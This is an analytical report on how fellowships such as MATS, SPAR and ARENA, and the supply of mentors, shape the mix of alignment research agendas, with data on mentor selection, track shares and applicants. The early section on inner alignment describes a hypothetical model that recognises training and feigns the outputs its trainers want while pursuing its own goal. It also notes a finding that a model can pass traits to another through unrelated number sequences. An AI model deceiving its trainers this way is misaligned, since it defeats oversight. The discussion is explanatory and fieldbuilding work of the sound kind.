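# How training programs and mentor supply shape which alignment agendas grow

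## How newcomers enter alignment research

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. It is the technical core of AI safety, a wider field that also includes policy, governance and security work against catastrophic risks from AI. Most newcomers to alignment research now enter through a fellowship, a funded program of several months in which they do research under an established researcher, called the mentor. Participants are called fellows, though MATS, the program that publishes the most about itself, called them "scholars" until late 2025. A fellow's project normally belongs to the mentor's agenda, a line of research with its own problem, methods and reason for thinking that success would make AI safer.

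### Inner alignment and the agendas that bear on it

Inner alignment is the problem of whether a trained model ends up pursuing the goal its developers trained it on or a different one. Training shapes a model's behaviour but leaves open what goal, if any, lies behind it. Suppose a developer trains a program to collect a coin in a video game, and the coin is at the far right of every training level. The program may learn to seek the coin or just to run right, and its scores will be the same in either case until someone moves the coin.

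The problem gets worse with very capable models, because good scores stop being informative. Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, explained why in a January 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. Training might produce a model that internally searches for ways to reach some goal of its own. If that model could recognise that it was in training, it would give the outputs its trainers wanted, whatever its goal. Kidd credited this picture to the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger. Kidd thought the models of the time looked messier, more like bundles of simple habits triggered by particular contexts, but he did not rule out the worse possibility.

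Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, which might let them see what goal the model learned in training. Those who do mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer these workings in detail, though in practice the label is used more broadly. In the list of projects that MATS offered for summer 2026, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind counts reading a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) as a legitimate tool alongside study of its internals.

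Other researchers deliberately train a "model organism", a model with a known hidden goal or bad habit, and then check whether their methods can detect and remove it. Evaluations measure what a model can do and how it behaves in set situations. They are less useful if the model recognises that it is being tested, and Nanda lists preventing that recognition among the uses of interpretability. Researchers in scalable oversight look for ways for people to judge output that is too long or too difficult to check directly. Those in AI control start from the working assumption that the model may be misaligned, and study what monitoring and restrictions would keep its use safe anyway.

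Two further agendas are mainly mathematical. Researchers in agent foundations study what goals, agents and rational choice are, largely without experiments on models. Abram Demski's group at MATS, for example, tries to state when people can justifiably trust an AI system, and tells applicants that their fit is roughly their philosophical skill multiplied by their mathematical skill. Researchers in learning theory study which of the many possible solutions training tends to find. Timaeus, which MATS counts among the organisations its alumni founded, works on singular learning theory, a branch of this field.

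The shares of researchers working on each agenda, in one cohort or in the whole field, make up the research mix.

### From introductory course to job

Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that run training programs, outlined the usual path for newcomers in *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers* (2026). The path runs from BlueDot to ARENA to SPAR to MATS, then to a junior and eventually a senior research job. Newcomers can skip steps, and MATS requires no earlier experience in AI safety.

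BlueDot Impact runs introductory courses. According to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, BlueDot's seven staff have reached more than 7,000 people, nearly 1,000 of whom now work full-time in AI safety. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a technical bootcamp in London that lasts about five weeks. The *Programs Directory*, a personal guide, describes a curriculum of deep learning, interpretability, reinforcement learning and evaluations, and lists the eighth round for May and June 2026.

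SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, pairs newcomers with mentors remotely and requires a smaller commitment than a full-time fellowship. It is the largest research program in the group. Kairos (2026), which runs SPAR, expected to accept well over 500 people in the latest round. About 6,000 had applied, up from 2,400 six months earlier.

MATS is a full-time program, mostly in person in Berkeley or London, that lasts 10 to 12 weeks. Applicants choose one or more broad tracks, such as Empirical, Theory, or Policy and Governance, and then apply to streams within them. A stream is one mentor, or a small group of mentors, with the fellows they supervise. Fellows can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, and a research manager on the MATS staff helps with planning and obstacles. For the cohort that starts in January 2027, MATS offers a stipend of $6,400 a month and,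 on technical tracks, up to $16,000 a month for computing (MATS, 2026). After the main program, fellows can apply for an extension of 6 to 12 months of funded research with continued mentoring, which can turn a summer's project into a year or more on one agenda. About 80% of those who have applied in recent cohorts got an extension.

Several other fellowships sit at about the same level:

- Astra, which Constellation runs in person, pairs emerging researchers with senior advisers in technical safety, governance, strategy or field-building.
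- LASR Labs is a research program in London.
- PIBBSS is an interdisciplinary program. Chris Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, a dataset of more than 600 alumni of various programs, includes 31 of its former fellows.
- The Anthropic Fellows Program puts newcomers on safety projects at that company. In one project that Anthropic describes, fellows found that a model can pass on a trait, such as a liking for owls, to another model through number sequences that have nothing to do with it.
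- The OpenAI Safety Fellowship runs from September 2026 to February 2027, with OpenAI researchers as mentors.

In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of the published evidence on hiring, Weronika Zurek found that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Zurek also found that programs produce plenty of capable junior researchers, but the field lacks senior people to supervise them. This shortage makes it worth tracking mentor supply, the number of places that willing and accepted mentors can offer on an agenda.

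### How MATS grew

MATS began in late 2021 as a part-time project of Stanford students, with Evan Hubinger as its only mentor. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) announced it that December as the "ML Alignment Theory Scholars" program. The organisers asked teachers on the Cambridge course that later became BlueDot for their most promising students. Those they picked did a paid six-week trial at ten hours a week, in which they worked through Hubinger's reading list and each wrote an explanation and extension of a piece of existing research he had selected. Hubinger then decided who would continue, and those who did spent two months on problems from his own list.

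The pilot's subject was alignment theory, which the organisers explained as reasoning about alignment from first principles rather than running experiments. Kidd, who took part, told Jacob Haimes, host of the podcast *Into AI Safety*, that the pilot had five people. It had only one mentor, so the first cohort had only one agenda. That means little in such a small pilot, but the basic arrangement, in which participants work on their mentor's agenda, has remained through every expansion since.

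SERI (2022) advertised six mentors for the second round of MATS, including Hubinger, Beth Barnes and John Wentworth. That cohort met in summer 2022 with 31 fellows and 7 mentors, and the next one, that winter, had 58 fellows and 17 mentors. The program's size changed little over the next two cohorts, with 60 fellows and 15 mentors in summer 2023 and 63 fellows and 20 mentors the following winter. Growth had resumed by summer 2025, when MATS (2025) reported 98 fellows and 57 mentors. The summer 2026 cohort was the largest so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. That autumn, MATS (2026) added a third annual cohort.

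The number of mentors has grown much faster than the number of fellows. There were more than four fellows per mentor in summer 2022 and 1.2 in summer 2026. In the "megastream", the biggest stream of 2026, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, the nonprofit Redwood Research and other organisations pitch projects in the first week. Several of them can supervise the same project, so each fellow does not necessarily have their own mentor. Experimental work, which the pilot left out, now has its own track.

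### Counting researchers and fellows

The most cited headcounts come from Stephen McAleese. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) put the number of full-time technical researchers at about 300. Its successor, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), put it at about 600, with another 500 people in non-technical work such as governance and advocacy.

McAleese made both estimates by listing organisations, including 70 technical ones in 2025, and estimating the staff of each. He looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, then made what he called an intuitive guess. Individual figures can change substantially. After readers commented on the 2022 list, McAleese cut the forecasting group Epoch from 10 researchers to 4. In 2025 a commenter put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40, compared with 30 in the table. McAleese accepted that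 he might be undercounting both DeepMind and Anthropic.

The growth rate is less reliable than the totals. McAleese fitted a curve to the 2025 data and estimated that technical staff grew 21% a year. But the data use each organisation's present headcount for every year since its founding, which overstates the early numbers and understates growth. Another commenter noticed that McAleese's figures for past years had all risen between the two editions, and inferred that the true current number might be 50 to 100% higher than the estimate.

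Alumni figures also suggest a larger field than McAleese counted. If nearly 1,000 BlueDot alumni work full-time in AI safety, they alone would nearly equal McAleese's total of 1,100. MATS reports 446 fellows over its first four years and says that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security. That is about 350 people, more than half of McAleese's technical total, although not all of them do technical work. Either these programs define an AI safety job more broadly than McAleese did or the count is low, and probably both are true.

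There does not seem to be a newer count with similar detail. In April 2026, Kairos and Constellation wrote of "a few thousand researchers" without saying how they reached that figure. Zurek lists a reliable headcount for 2026 among the things the field should publish but has not.

Zurek's review puts the number of people who will finish research fellowships in 2026 at 2,000 to 2,500, a figure that Kairos and Constellation had already published. The figure comes from a projection for 20 programs, based on public and private information and extrapolated from actual data that ended in late 2024. It may already be too low, because SPAR alone now takes more than 500 people in a round, and its last two rounds opened about six months apart.

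The figures support the claim that the training programs' yearly intake is large compared with the field it feeds, but not that the field trains about four newcomers a year for every researcher it has. McAleese counted full-time posts at a point in time, whereas the projection counts places over a year, including remote and part-time places that last a few months. The 20 programs also include several in governance and policy, whose staff McAleese put in the separate non-technical total. And the same fellow can be counted more than once, since Clay found 13 people who had gone directly between MATS and SPAR. If the programs lean towards some agendas, the whole field could lean the same way within a few years.

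### Who can teach, and where the need is

There are good reasons to expect training programs to favor some agendas over others. An agenda with many willing mentors can take on many fellows, regardless of how many researchers it already has. It may attract more if it offers starter projects defined well enough for a newcomer to finish in weeks. An agenda's first or best-known mentors may also have a lasting influence on who works on it and what they study, which is called a founder effect. Kidd told Haimes that he began to worry about "massive founder effects" once the second cohort had grown to 30 and funding had arrived for 60, because he had picked its mentors largely from people whose writing had influenced him or who worked nearby. Kidd also called mentorship the main bottleneck in AI safety, and MATS has said it aims to widen the field as far as is prudent, given the mentors and talent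 available.

The alternative is to place people by marginal value, the good that one more researcher would do on an agenda given how many already work on it. Suppose agenda A is twice as important as agenda B, but A has 100 researchers and B has 10. If returns diminish so that each doubling of an agenda's staff adds the same amount of progress, the value of one more person is roughly the agenda's importance divided by its headcount. That is 2/100, or 0.02, for A and 1/10, or 0.1, for B, so a newcomer does about five times as much good on B, even though it is the less important agenda.

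If nobody on B has time to teach, and a newcomer without supervision gets a tenth as much done, the value of joining B falls to 0.01, half that of joining A. A program director who cared only about marginal value would then send the newcomer to A. So a cohort that concentrates in the agendas with the most mentors doesn't, on its own, prove that anyone has ignored value. The calculation can change again over a longer period, because a fellow who struggles through on B this year may be able to mentor others on B in three years. The field's research mix could follow the supply of mentors or judgments about where one more researcher would do the most good. These explanations can be told apart only where an agenda keeps growing because it has mentors, even after the people who know it best would rather the next researcher went elsewhere.

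## How mentor places and applicants' choices set a cohort's mix

Every MATS fellow joins a stream, so the program sets most of a cohort's research mix when it chooses mentors and decides how many fellows each can take. In a post about its winter 2024-25 cohort, MATS described this process as a "chain of trust" in which staff pick advisors, the advisors rate would-be mentors, the mentors pick fellows, and the fellows often pick their own projects.

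Ryan Kidd, who built the first version of the process, told Haimes that how much good a line of research will do is very hard to assess, and that he did not think he could assess it directly. So at each step MATS defers to the people best placed to judge the next step, while keeping some say.

### From advisors to projects

That winter 87 people applied to mentor. They told MATS they expected to take about 223 fellows in total, an average of 2.6 each. MATS planned to accept 80 fellows, only 36% of that total.

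To choose among the applicants, staff drew up a list of about 100 possible advisors and invited about 30, of whom 12 were available. They came from research nonprofits, safety teams at AI companies, policy think tanks and grantmakers. Most worked in several fields, so the following numbers overlap:

- Six worked on control or red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses).
- Six worked on interpretability.
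- Five worked on evaluations or demonstrations of misalignment.
- Five worked on governance, national security or information security.
- Three worked on scalable oversight.
- Three worked on cooperative AI (how AI systems can cooperate with one another and with people), value alignment or agent foundations. Only one of these worked on agent foundations.

Advisors mostly rated people in their own fields. They could give each applicant a score from 1 to 10 and a level of confidence, and could also state a minimum and an ideal number of fellows. They also declared conflicts of interest. The median applicant got four ratings, and all but one got at least three.

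MATS relied mainly on average scores. As a rule of thumb, it accepted everyone with an average of 7 or above. It accepted some people between 5 and 7 to widen the range of research and to offset biases it suspected in its group of advisors. In neglected areas, it gave extra attention to the advisors who specialised in them. MATS set the cut-offs partly with its target of 80 fellows in mind.

An average of four scores is a fairly rough measure. MATS has not published how much its advisors disagreed, but if their scores for the same person typically varied by 1.5 points, the average of four would vary by about 0.75. Someone the whole field would rate at 6.5 would then average 7 or higher about a quarter of the time. Agent foundations had only one specialist, so "extra attention to specialists" there meant giving more weight to one person's opinion.

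MATS then decided how many fellows each accepted mentor would get. It used the advisors' scores and recommendations and, for returning mentors, ratings from their former fellows and from its research managers. It then accepted one latecomer because they were very prominent in the field. Some mentors took fewer fellows than MATS offered them, so it offered the spare places to other mentors and to people on its waiting list. It ended up with 77 fellows.

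The last link, in which fellows pick projects, has less influence on the cohort's mix than it might seem. In surveys for the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, the most common arrangement was for mentors to "shape" their fellows' research. Some mentors went further and assigned a topic or offered a list of topics. A fellow may therefore have a lot of freedom to choose a research question but very little say in which agenda it serves.

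The process has become more selective since then. Kidd told Haimes that 275 people applied to mentor in a summer cohort, apparently in 2026, and that MATS rejected about 80% of them with the help of 30 advisors. It accepted roughly the top 10% outright and rejected the bottom 40%. About half of the accepted mentors came from the group in between. For returning mentors in this group, staff considered past ratings from fellows and MATS staff. For new ones, they listed the agendas they thought deserved a boost, added mentors for those, and filled the remaining places on merit.

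These figures imply about 55 accepted mentors, well below the 100 that MATS announced for summer 2026. The others presumably joined by another route, perhaps as co-mentors in a group stream. Even so, staff now have a good deal of discretion. If half of the accepted mentors come from the middle group, MATS's own views about which agendas need support can change the mix substantially.

### Whether outsiders can check the advisors

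The post on mentor selection was meant to let funders and collaborators trust the process without seeing individual ratings. One commenter replied that it did not contain enough information for that, because knowing that some advisors work at AI companies or are interested in control reveals little about their judgment. The commenter wanted MATS to publish the advisors' names, which would also make particular people accountable for the results.

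MATS answered that it had promised not to identify advisors without their consent. It compared the arrangement to anonymous peer review, in which reviewers can be honest about colleagues without fear of reprisals and journal editors are responsible for the integrity of the process. MATS staff and the program's main funders filled the editors' role. The commenter was not convinced, because anonymous review is a recent invention in science and, in the commenter's opinion, has not worked very well. The commenter suggested letting advisors choose whether to be public, and thought this had helped at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker, even though only a minority of the people who recommend its grants had chosen to be public.

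MATS later did roughly this, naming 10 of the 12 advisors, including Buck Shlegeris, Ethan Perez, Marius Hobbhahn and Neel Nanda, and saying that the other two had asked to stay anonymous. All 10 also advised on the summer 2025 cohort, for which MATS named five more. Two of these five, Jesse Clifton and Caspar Oesterheld, work on cooperation between AI systems, a field in which only two of the original 12 had worked.

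Naming the advisors partly answers the objection, because anyone who knows the field can see which perspectives the group includes and which it lacks. They can also see that several advisors, including Nanda and Perez, had been MATS mentors. MATS disregarded advisors' ratings of themselves, but a mentor who rates other people in the same research area still helps decide how large that area will be. Outsiders can't check whether this affected the ratings, because MATS doesn't publish them or the names of the people it turned down.

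The totals for each track are at least a partial check on whether advisors favoured their own fields. Half of the advisors worked on interpretability, yet would-be mentors in that track had the lowest acceptance rate, so any favouritism didn't help them. But half also worked on control or red-teaming, and the oversight and control track had the highest rate.

### Working out an agenda's share

An agenda's share of a cohort is its number of mentors times its average number of places per mentor, divided by the cohort's total places. MATS published enough data on its winter 2024-25 cohort to calculate this share for each of its five tracks. The "agency" track combined agent foundations, cooperative AI and research on how AI systems could learn or acquire human values.

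| Track | Would-be mentors | Accepted mentors | Acceptance rate | Fellows | Fellows per mentor | Share of fellows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 61% | 24 | 2.2 | 31% |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 29% | 18 | 2.6 | 23% |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 57% | 17 | 2.1 | 22% |
| Agency | 15 | 6 | 40% | 10 | 1.7 | 13% |
| Governance | 15 | 6 | 40% | 8 | 1.3 | 10% |
| All tracks | 86 | 38 | 44% | 77 | 2.0 | 100% |

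The would-be mentors add up to 86 instead of 87, and MATS does not explain the difference. The acceptance rates and the number of fellows per mentor are calculated from MATS's counts.

Interpretability had the most would-be mentors, 28% of the total. MATS accepted only 29% of them, compared with 44% across all tracks, so interpretability's share of accepted mentors fell to 18%. But those mentors had larger streams than average, 2.6 fellows each compared with 2.0, which raised the track's share of fellows to 23%. The mentor list alone therefore understated interpretability's place in the cohort. Governance and agency combined made up 32% of accepted mentors but had 18 fellows, the same number as interpretability.

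Governance had a smaller share of fellows than of mentors because its streams were small. It had 17% of the would-be mentors and 16% of the accepted ones, so mentor selection made little difference. But its mentors had only 1.3 fellows each, which left it with 10% of the cohort. MATS has not said whether these mentors asked for fewer fellows or were given fewer than they wanted.

If MATS had divided its 77 places in proportion to the would-be mentors on each track, oversight and control would have had about 16 fellows instead of 24, and evaluations about 12 or 13 instead of 17. Interpretability would have had 21 or 22 instead of 18, and agency and governance about 13 each. The choice of mentors and stream sizes therefore moved about 12 places, or 16% of the cohort, from these last three tracks to the first two.

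This comparison gives only a rough idea of scale. It assumes every would-be mentor asked for the same number of fellows, which they surely did not. It also takes the pool of applicants as given, although people may apply partly because they expect MATS to want their kind of research. Even so, it indicates that staff and advisors made a real difference to the mix, but a smaller one than the people who offered to mentor.

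One large stream can affect a cohort's mix as much as a change of policy. If an interpretability mentor with five fellows had withdrawn from that cohort and MATS had given all five places to governance mentors, interpretability would have dropped from 18 fellows (23%) to 13 (17%), and governance would have risen from 8 (10%) to 13 (17%).

In winter 2023-24, Nanda alone supervised 10 of the 63 fellows, and interpretability made up 44% of that cohort's research. Without those 10 fellows, the share would have been about 34%. Streams were also getting larger in general. The median fellow shared a mentor with one other fellow in summer 2024 and with two in winter 2024-25.

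### Why mentors' time is still scarce

Mentorship can be a bottleneck even though would-be mentors ask for almost three times as many fellows as MATS can take, partly because the advisors don't rate all willing mentors highly. One reader of the post on mentor selection was surprised that 87 people had applied, having assumed that senior researchers were too busy. MATS turned down more than half of its would-be mentors and still finished three fellows short of its target. It said that it had been less successful than it hoped at adding mentors late on.

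Mentoring also takes time away from research. In *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues surveyed that cohort's mentors, and 95% said that one more fellow would have taken time from their own projects. The median fellow reported two hours a week of communication with their mentor, and the average was three. At those rates, a mentor with a stream of four fellows spends eight to twelve hours a week on communication, unless they see several fellows together.

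The survey did not measure how much progress the mentors would have lost, and an extra fellow may also help with a mentor's research. But far fewer mentors than expected said taking part had advanced their own agenda. Rocket and colleagues attributed this to first-time mentors who had hoped for more than ten weeks could deliver. The benefits mentors reported most often were helping new researchers and gaining mentoring experience. Mentors who mainly want faster progress on their own work therefore have reason to keep their streams small, even if the field might gain from larger ones.

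That winter, MATS could not afford as many fellows as its mentors wanted, so its executives divided the places according to how much good they thought one more fellow would do with each mentor, up to the maximum that mentor had set. An experienced mentor might get four fellows before a less experienced one got any, but a new mentor's first fellow might be worth more than an experienced mentor's eighth.

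This is a judgment of marginal value, but it compares only mentors whom MATS has already selected, and it cannot raise the maximum number of fellows a mentor will take. If an agenda has two mentors who will take two fellows each, it gets at most four fellows, even if the executives think a fifth would do more good there than anyone else in the cohort.

Rocket and colleagues wrote that MATS simplified its choices through "mentor-centric" selection, which means choosing the mentors first and then looking for fellows who meet each mentor's requirements. They favored this approach because the amount of money MATS raises depends partly on how keen funders are on the mentors, and because mentors are the best judges of who can contribute to their projects. If MATS instead admitted the most promising newcomers first and then found supervision for them, the newcomers' interests would have more influence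 on the cohort's mix.

"Greedy" selection means making the next cohort as good as possible while giving up little for the sake of later ones. For example, MATS was unlikely to save money for a future cohort when it could fund one more fellow now, because the applicants it narrowly rejected were usually talented.

Choosing mentors only for what they would produce this year has a disadvantage, because some agendas need investment before they can take many people. Suppose MATS has one spare place. An established mentor would probably use it to produce a good paper. A first-time mentor on an agenda with few researchers might produce less this year, but learn enough to supervise four fellows the year after. A program that looked only at this year's output would choose the established mentor every time, and the other agenda would never build up its supply of mentors.

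In practice, MATS was less strict. When it assessed mentors, it considered how much their agenda would reduce catastrophic risk, what trusted experts thought, the mentors' experience, and whether unusual work might open up a new direction. It also asked what each mentor would do without MATS and whether another source, such as a university, already supplied people for the same kind of research. It worried about supporting too many mentors with one style of research, because a program with about 60 fellows could unintentionally steer a field that it estimated had about 500 technical researchers. Rocket and colleagues described all these considerations as heuristics and did not say how much weight each one had.

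MATS has tried to add governance research but has lacked the mentors for it. In the comments on the retrospective, a reader who worked in AI policy argued that the program had too much interpretability and too little governance. The reader pointed out that fellows' interests resulted from whom MATS selected. ERA, another fellowship, was about to have two-thirds of its fellows on governance projects, so a different mix was possible.

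MATS replied that it had been trying to recruit governance mentors. In winter 2022-23 it supported two, but neither took fellows beyond the initial training. It approached seven more people for summer 2023, and only one was interested. Another attempt that winter had little success. Before the two cohorts that followed, it contacted 25 researchers and asked them to tell others, and seven people expressed interest. By then it had four governance mentors for summer 2024. MATS thought that most of the available mentors were already working with other fellowships, and that its association with alignment research and with a particular social scene in Berkeley might put others off.

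Both sides in this exchange thought that mentors determined what fellows worked on, but they disagreed about how much a program could change who its mentors were. The later figures give some support to each side. By winter 2024-25 the program had 15 would-be governance mentors, so persistent recruiting, or growing interest in the subject, had ended the original shortage. But this took about two years, and the track still had only eight fellows.

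### What applicants want and where they end up

When MATS charted the interests of 1,331 applicants and 54 potential mentors for its 2024 cohorts, interpretability came first in both groups. A cohort full of interpretability fellows could therefore result from the supply of mentors, the applicants' interests, or a general enthusiasm that affected both.

In the winter 2023-24 MATS cohort, popularity made a mentor's stream harder to enter and presumably let the mentor choose stronger people, but it did not add places. Rocket and colleagues reported that MATS accepted 15% of its 429 applicants, while individual mentors accepted between 2.6% and 33%. A mentor with two places would have had about 77 applicants at the lowest rate and about six at the highest, but would have taken two fellows either way.

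Only applicants with several offers have much of a choice between agendas. One applicant for summer 2024, who described the process in *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, interviewed with 12 of the 40 mentors for quite different kinds of research. The applicant got five offers, which was unusual, but took an opportunity elsewhere. When someone declined an offer, MATS invited another applicant from further down the mentor's ranking, so the place stayed on the same agenda.

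MATS streams had mostly reviewed their own applicants, but for summer 2026 the program screened everyone centrally first. The most detailed account is MATS (2026), an unsigned web analysis, dated 10 May 2026, of the program's application data. Its commentary sometimes contradicts its numbers, so the counts are more useful than the conclusions. According to the commentary, for instance, control and oversight streams strongly marked applicants down for mathematical skill, but the coefficient in the table is slightly positive.

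Once applicants had chosen their tracks, a language model removed those who clearly fell below a minimum standard. Language models then scored the rest against set criteria. Those who scored well enough applied to particular streams, and each stream ranked the people it wanted. According to MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 1,991 of 2,203 applicants passed the first stage and 804 reached the third. Streams ranked 189 of these, and 126 got offers, or 5.7% of all applicants.

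| Track chosen | Applied | Reached third stage | Ranked by a stream | Got an offer | Offers per 100 applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 1,683 | 638 | 147 | 107 | 6.4 |
| Theory | 687 | 229 | 75 | 36 | 5.2 |
| Policy and strategy | 445 | 201 | 30 | 17 | 3.8 |
| Technical governance | 373 | 157 | 25 | 20 | 5.4 |
| Compute infrastructure | 277 | 69 | 14 | 6 | 2.2 |
| All applicants | 2,203 | 804 | 189 | 126 | 5.7 |

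The rows overlap because someone who chose both Empirical and Theory appears in both. The 36 offers in the Theory row went to people who had included Theory among their choices, and some of them may have joined an empirical stream, so the table can't give the cohort's mix. It does show that about 76% of all applicants chose the Empirical track, as did 85% of those who got an offer.

It also shows that MATS was not short of acceptable applicants. Besides the 126 people with offers, the waiting list had 63 people whom at least one stream had ranked. More than half of the ranked applicants who had chosen Theory got no offer. Since streams had already said they would consider these people, more places would probably have meant more fellows, up to a point.

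The clearest evidence about supply and demand comes from comparing research areas. MATS's *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* groups the empirical streams by subject and counts the people who applied to at least one stream in each group.

| Research area | Streams | Applicants | Applicants per stream | Ranked applicants | Ranked applicants per stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 8 | 604 | 76 | 41 | 5.1 |
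| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 11 | 699 | 64 | 60 | 5.5 |
| Control and oversight | 13 | 627 | 48 | 59 | 4.5 |

Interpretability had almost as many applicants as control and oversight (604 compared with 627), but it had five fewer streams, and those streams ranked 41 people compared with 59. In all three areas, streams ranked about five applicants each, whether there were 48 or 76 applicants per stream. If applicants' interest had determined how many people were ranked, interpretability and control should have had nearly the same number.

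The figures cover only three groups, and streams can rank more people than they have places for. They also understate interpretability's share of the cohort, because they leave out a large interpretability stream that runs its own selection. Still, the pattern fits the earlier one, in which popular mentors' streams were harder to get into but no larger.

Central screening could also affect the mix because different areas look for different skills. Interpretability streams tended to rank people with strong mathematics and relevant research experience, while control and oversight streams gave more weight to software engineering and soft skills. Yet everyone on the Empirical track got the same kind of overall score, in which mathematics counted for only 7%. Screening might therefore reject a good mathematician with little else to offer before any interpretability mentor saw the application.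 As long as enough other applicants remain, this changes who gets the interpretability places but not how many there are.

Applicants' preferences had more influence on which stream each person joined. Of the 108 people who had accepted an offer, 40 (37%) joined their first choice, according to MATS's *B2 — Stream–applicant matching*. Another 21 joined their second choice and five their third, so 61% got one of their top three. Twenty-four joined a stream further down their list. The remaining 18 (17%) joined a stream they had not listed, often because they had not submitted a list.

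That is a fairly good result for a competitive program, but it measures how well applicants matched with mentors more than with agendas. Someone who wanted one interpretability mentor and got another counts as missing their first choice, though their agenda is the same. Someone who preferred agent foundations but saw only one suitable stream may have put a control stream first because it seemed easier to get into. The lists record applicants' preferences among the available streams, adjusted for their chances of getting in.

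Many applicants were also flexible. In MATS's *B9 — Does applying to more streams improve an applicant's chances?*, more than half applied to six or more streams, and the average was about eight. Streams ranked 5.5% of those who applied to one or two, compared with 29.5% of those who applied to 16 to 20. The commentary attributes most of this gap to stronger candidates applying more widely. That may be right, but in the model that includes both the number of applications and the quality score, the number of applications has the larger coefficient.

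Applying widely makes sense for anyone who can't be sure of a place, but it also means that a person with a mild preference for one agenda will often end up on another that has more places. The pages on matching and on stream choice list 1,059 people at the third stage, while the funnel shows 804, and the analysis does not reconcile the two. The larger number covers everyone who applied to at least one stream, perhaps including some whom central screening later removed. Using it instead of 804 lowers the success rate at that stage from 24% to 18%, but does not change the number of people ranked or accepted.

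### Supply, demand and the selection in between

Within a single cohort, mentor places affect the mix much more than applicants' choices do. In winter 2024-25, the interpretability streams had 18 of the 77 fellows, or 23%. If twice as many people had applied to those streams, that share would have stayed the same and each applicant's chance of getting in would have halved. If the interpretability mentors had instead had twice as many places, with enough good applicants and no cuts elsewhere, the track would have had 36 of 95 fellows, or 38%.

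The supply of mentors depends on who is selected as well as who is willing to teach. Between winter 2024-25 and summer 2026, the number of would-be mentors rose from 87 to 275, on Kidd's figures. Completed applications from would-be fellows rose from 878 to 2,210, according to MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*. The number of fellows rose only from 77 to a planned 120. Because both groups grew faster than the number of places, the advisors and staff who choose between mentors have more room to decide what the cohort works on. They could fill it with any of several mixes of research, provided that the agendas they want have mentors who meet their standard.

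Applicant demand would matter more if streams ran out of suitable applicants, which may happen in small, specialised areas. In 2026, the two security streams together ranked only four of their 142 applicants. They may also have ranked so few because they had very few places, but the analysis does not give the number of places per stream.

Fellows have more say in pooled streams such as the megastream. In one such stream that MATS describes, fellows can pitch their own projects, and the program then matches people to projects and mentors partly by interest. A project that nobody wants may get no fellows, even if its mentor had time to supervise some. In the rest of the program, mentors and staff set the number of places on each agenda before the fellows arrive. In its current process, for the cohort starting in January 2027, MATS uses rankings from both applicants and mentors to make final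 offers, but it still begins with a fixed set of streams.

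## Why agendas with easy first projects attract more people

Mentors and program staff largely decide how many fellows in a cohort work on each agenda. They have less control over what applicants want to work on and who stays with an agenda after the program. Both depend partly on how soon a beginner can get a result. Easy first projects let people try an agenda before they have a mentor, and give them something to show a program or funder.

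### What a beginner can finish in ten weeks

The autumn 2026 round of MATS ran from 28 September to 4 December, just under ten weeks, so fellows had little time to find a question. In interpretability, a question can be as narrow as one behaviour of one small model. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) mentions the well-known example of a small model that learned modular addition (adding numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock). The model used a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect. A newcomer can train a similar model on subtraction and check whether it uses the same method.

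In agent foundations, a newcomer may first have to work out what the question is. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey meant to recruit mathematicians, gives two accounts of what an agent is. In one, an agent chooses whatever maximises its expected utility. In the other, it predicts the observations it would like to receive and acts to make those predictions come true. Levine points out that the utility account assumes unlimited computing power, which no real agent has. A fellow could spend ten weeks learning where such definitions fail and come to understand the subject much better, but might have no results to show at the end.

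Agent foundations research costs less than interpretability research because most of it needs no models, but interpretability is nearly as cheap when the models are tiny. Neel Nanda released a set of toy language models with only a few layers, and many beginners' problems use them. However, findings about toy models may not hold for large ones.

Interpretability also has better free tools. Nanda's software library TransformerLens lets researchers load an open model and record or change what happens inside it without writing that code themselves. Nanda's website Neuroscope shows the passages of text that most strongly activate each neuron in a model, so a beginner needs only a web browser to look for patterns. The main tools of agent foundations are logic, probability and game theory, which take years to learn.

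Feedback is faster in interpretability too. A researcher who thinks one part of a small model does a certain job can switch that part off and see within minutes whether the model gets worse at it. The test can mislead them, because other parts sometimes take over the job. In agent foundations, software can now check a proof, and Levine describes one project that also writes some of the proofs automatically. But a correct proof doesn't show that its definitions fit real AI systems, and evidence on that may take years.

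An interpretability project is more likely to give a beginner something to publish, since even a modest finding about one model can become a post or a workshop paper. Publication normally takes longer than the program. According to MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, only 12 of 87 fellows in the most recent cohort it covers had published anything after about six months, compared with 203 of 295 in the four cohorts before that. MATS does not split these figures by agenda, so they can't show how large interpretability's advantage is.

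### Problem lists, courses and prizes

The best-known set of starter projects is *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a series of posts by Nanda, who has now worked with about 60 MATS fellows. The series began in late 2022 with a guide to getting started and sorted the problems by subject and difficulty. Jay Bailey's *Spreadsheet for 200 concrete problems in interpretability* (2023) collected them so that people could find a suitable problem, avoid duplicating work and look for collaborators.

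A public tracker, confusingly also called *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, breaks the list into 339 entries with grades from A (easiest) to D. Counting them shows what a beginner would have found:

- 64 entries, about a fifth, have grade A. One asks for a model that sorts short lists of numbers and an explanation of how it does so.
- 25 of those 64 are about features that language models have learned. Many of them involve browsing through neurons in Neuroscope.
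- None of the 22 entries on reinforcement learning has grade A. These include the coin-collecting program used earlier to illustrate inner alignment. Working out what happens inside it has grade C.

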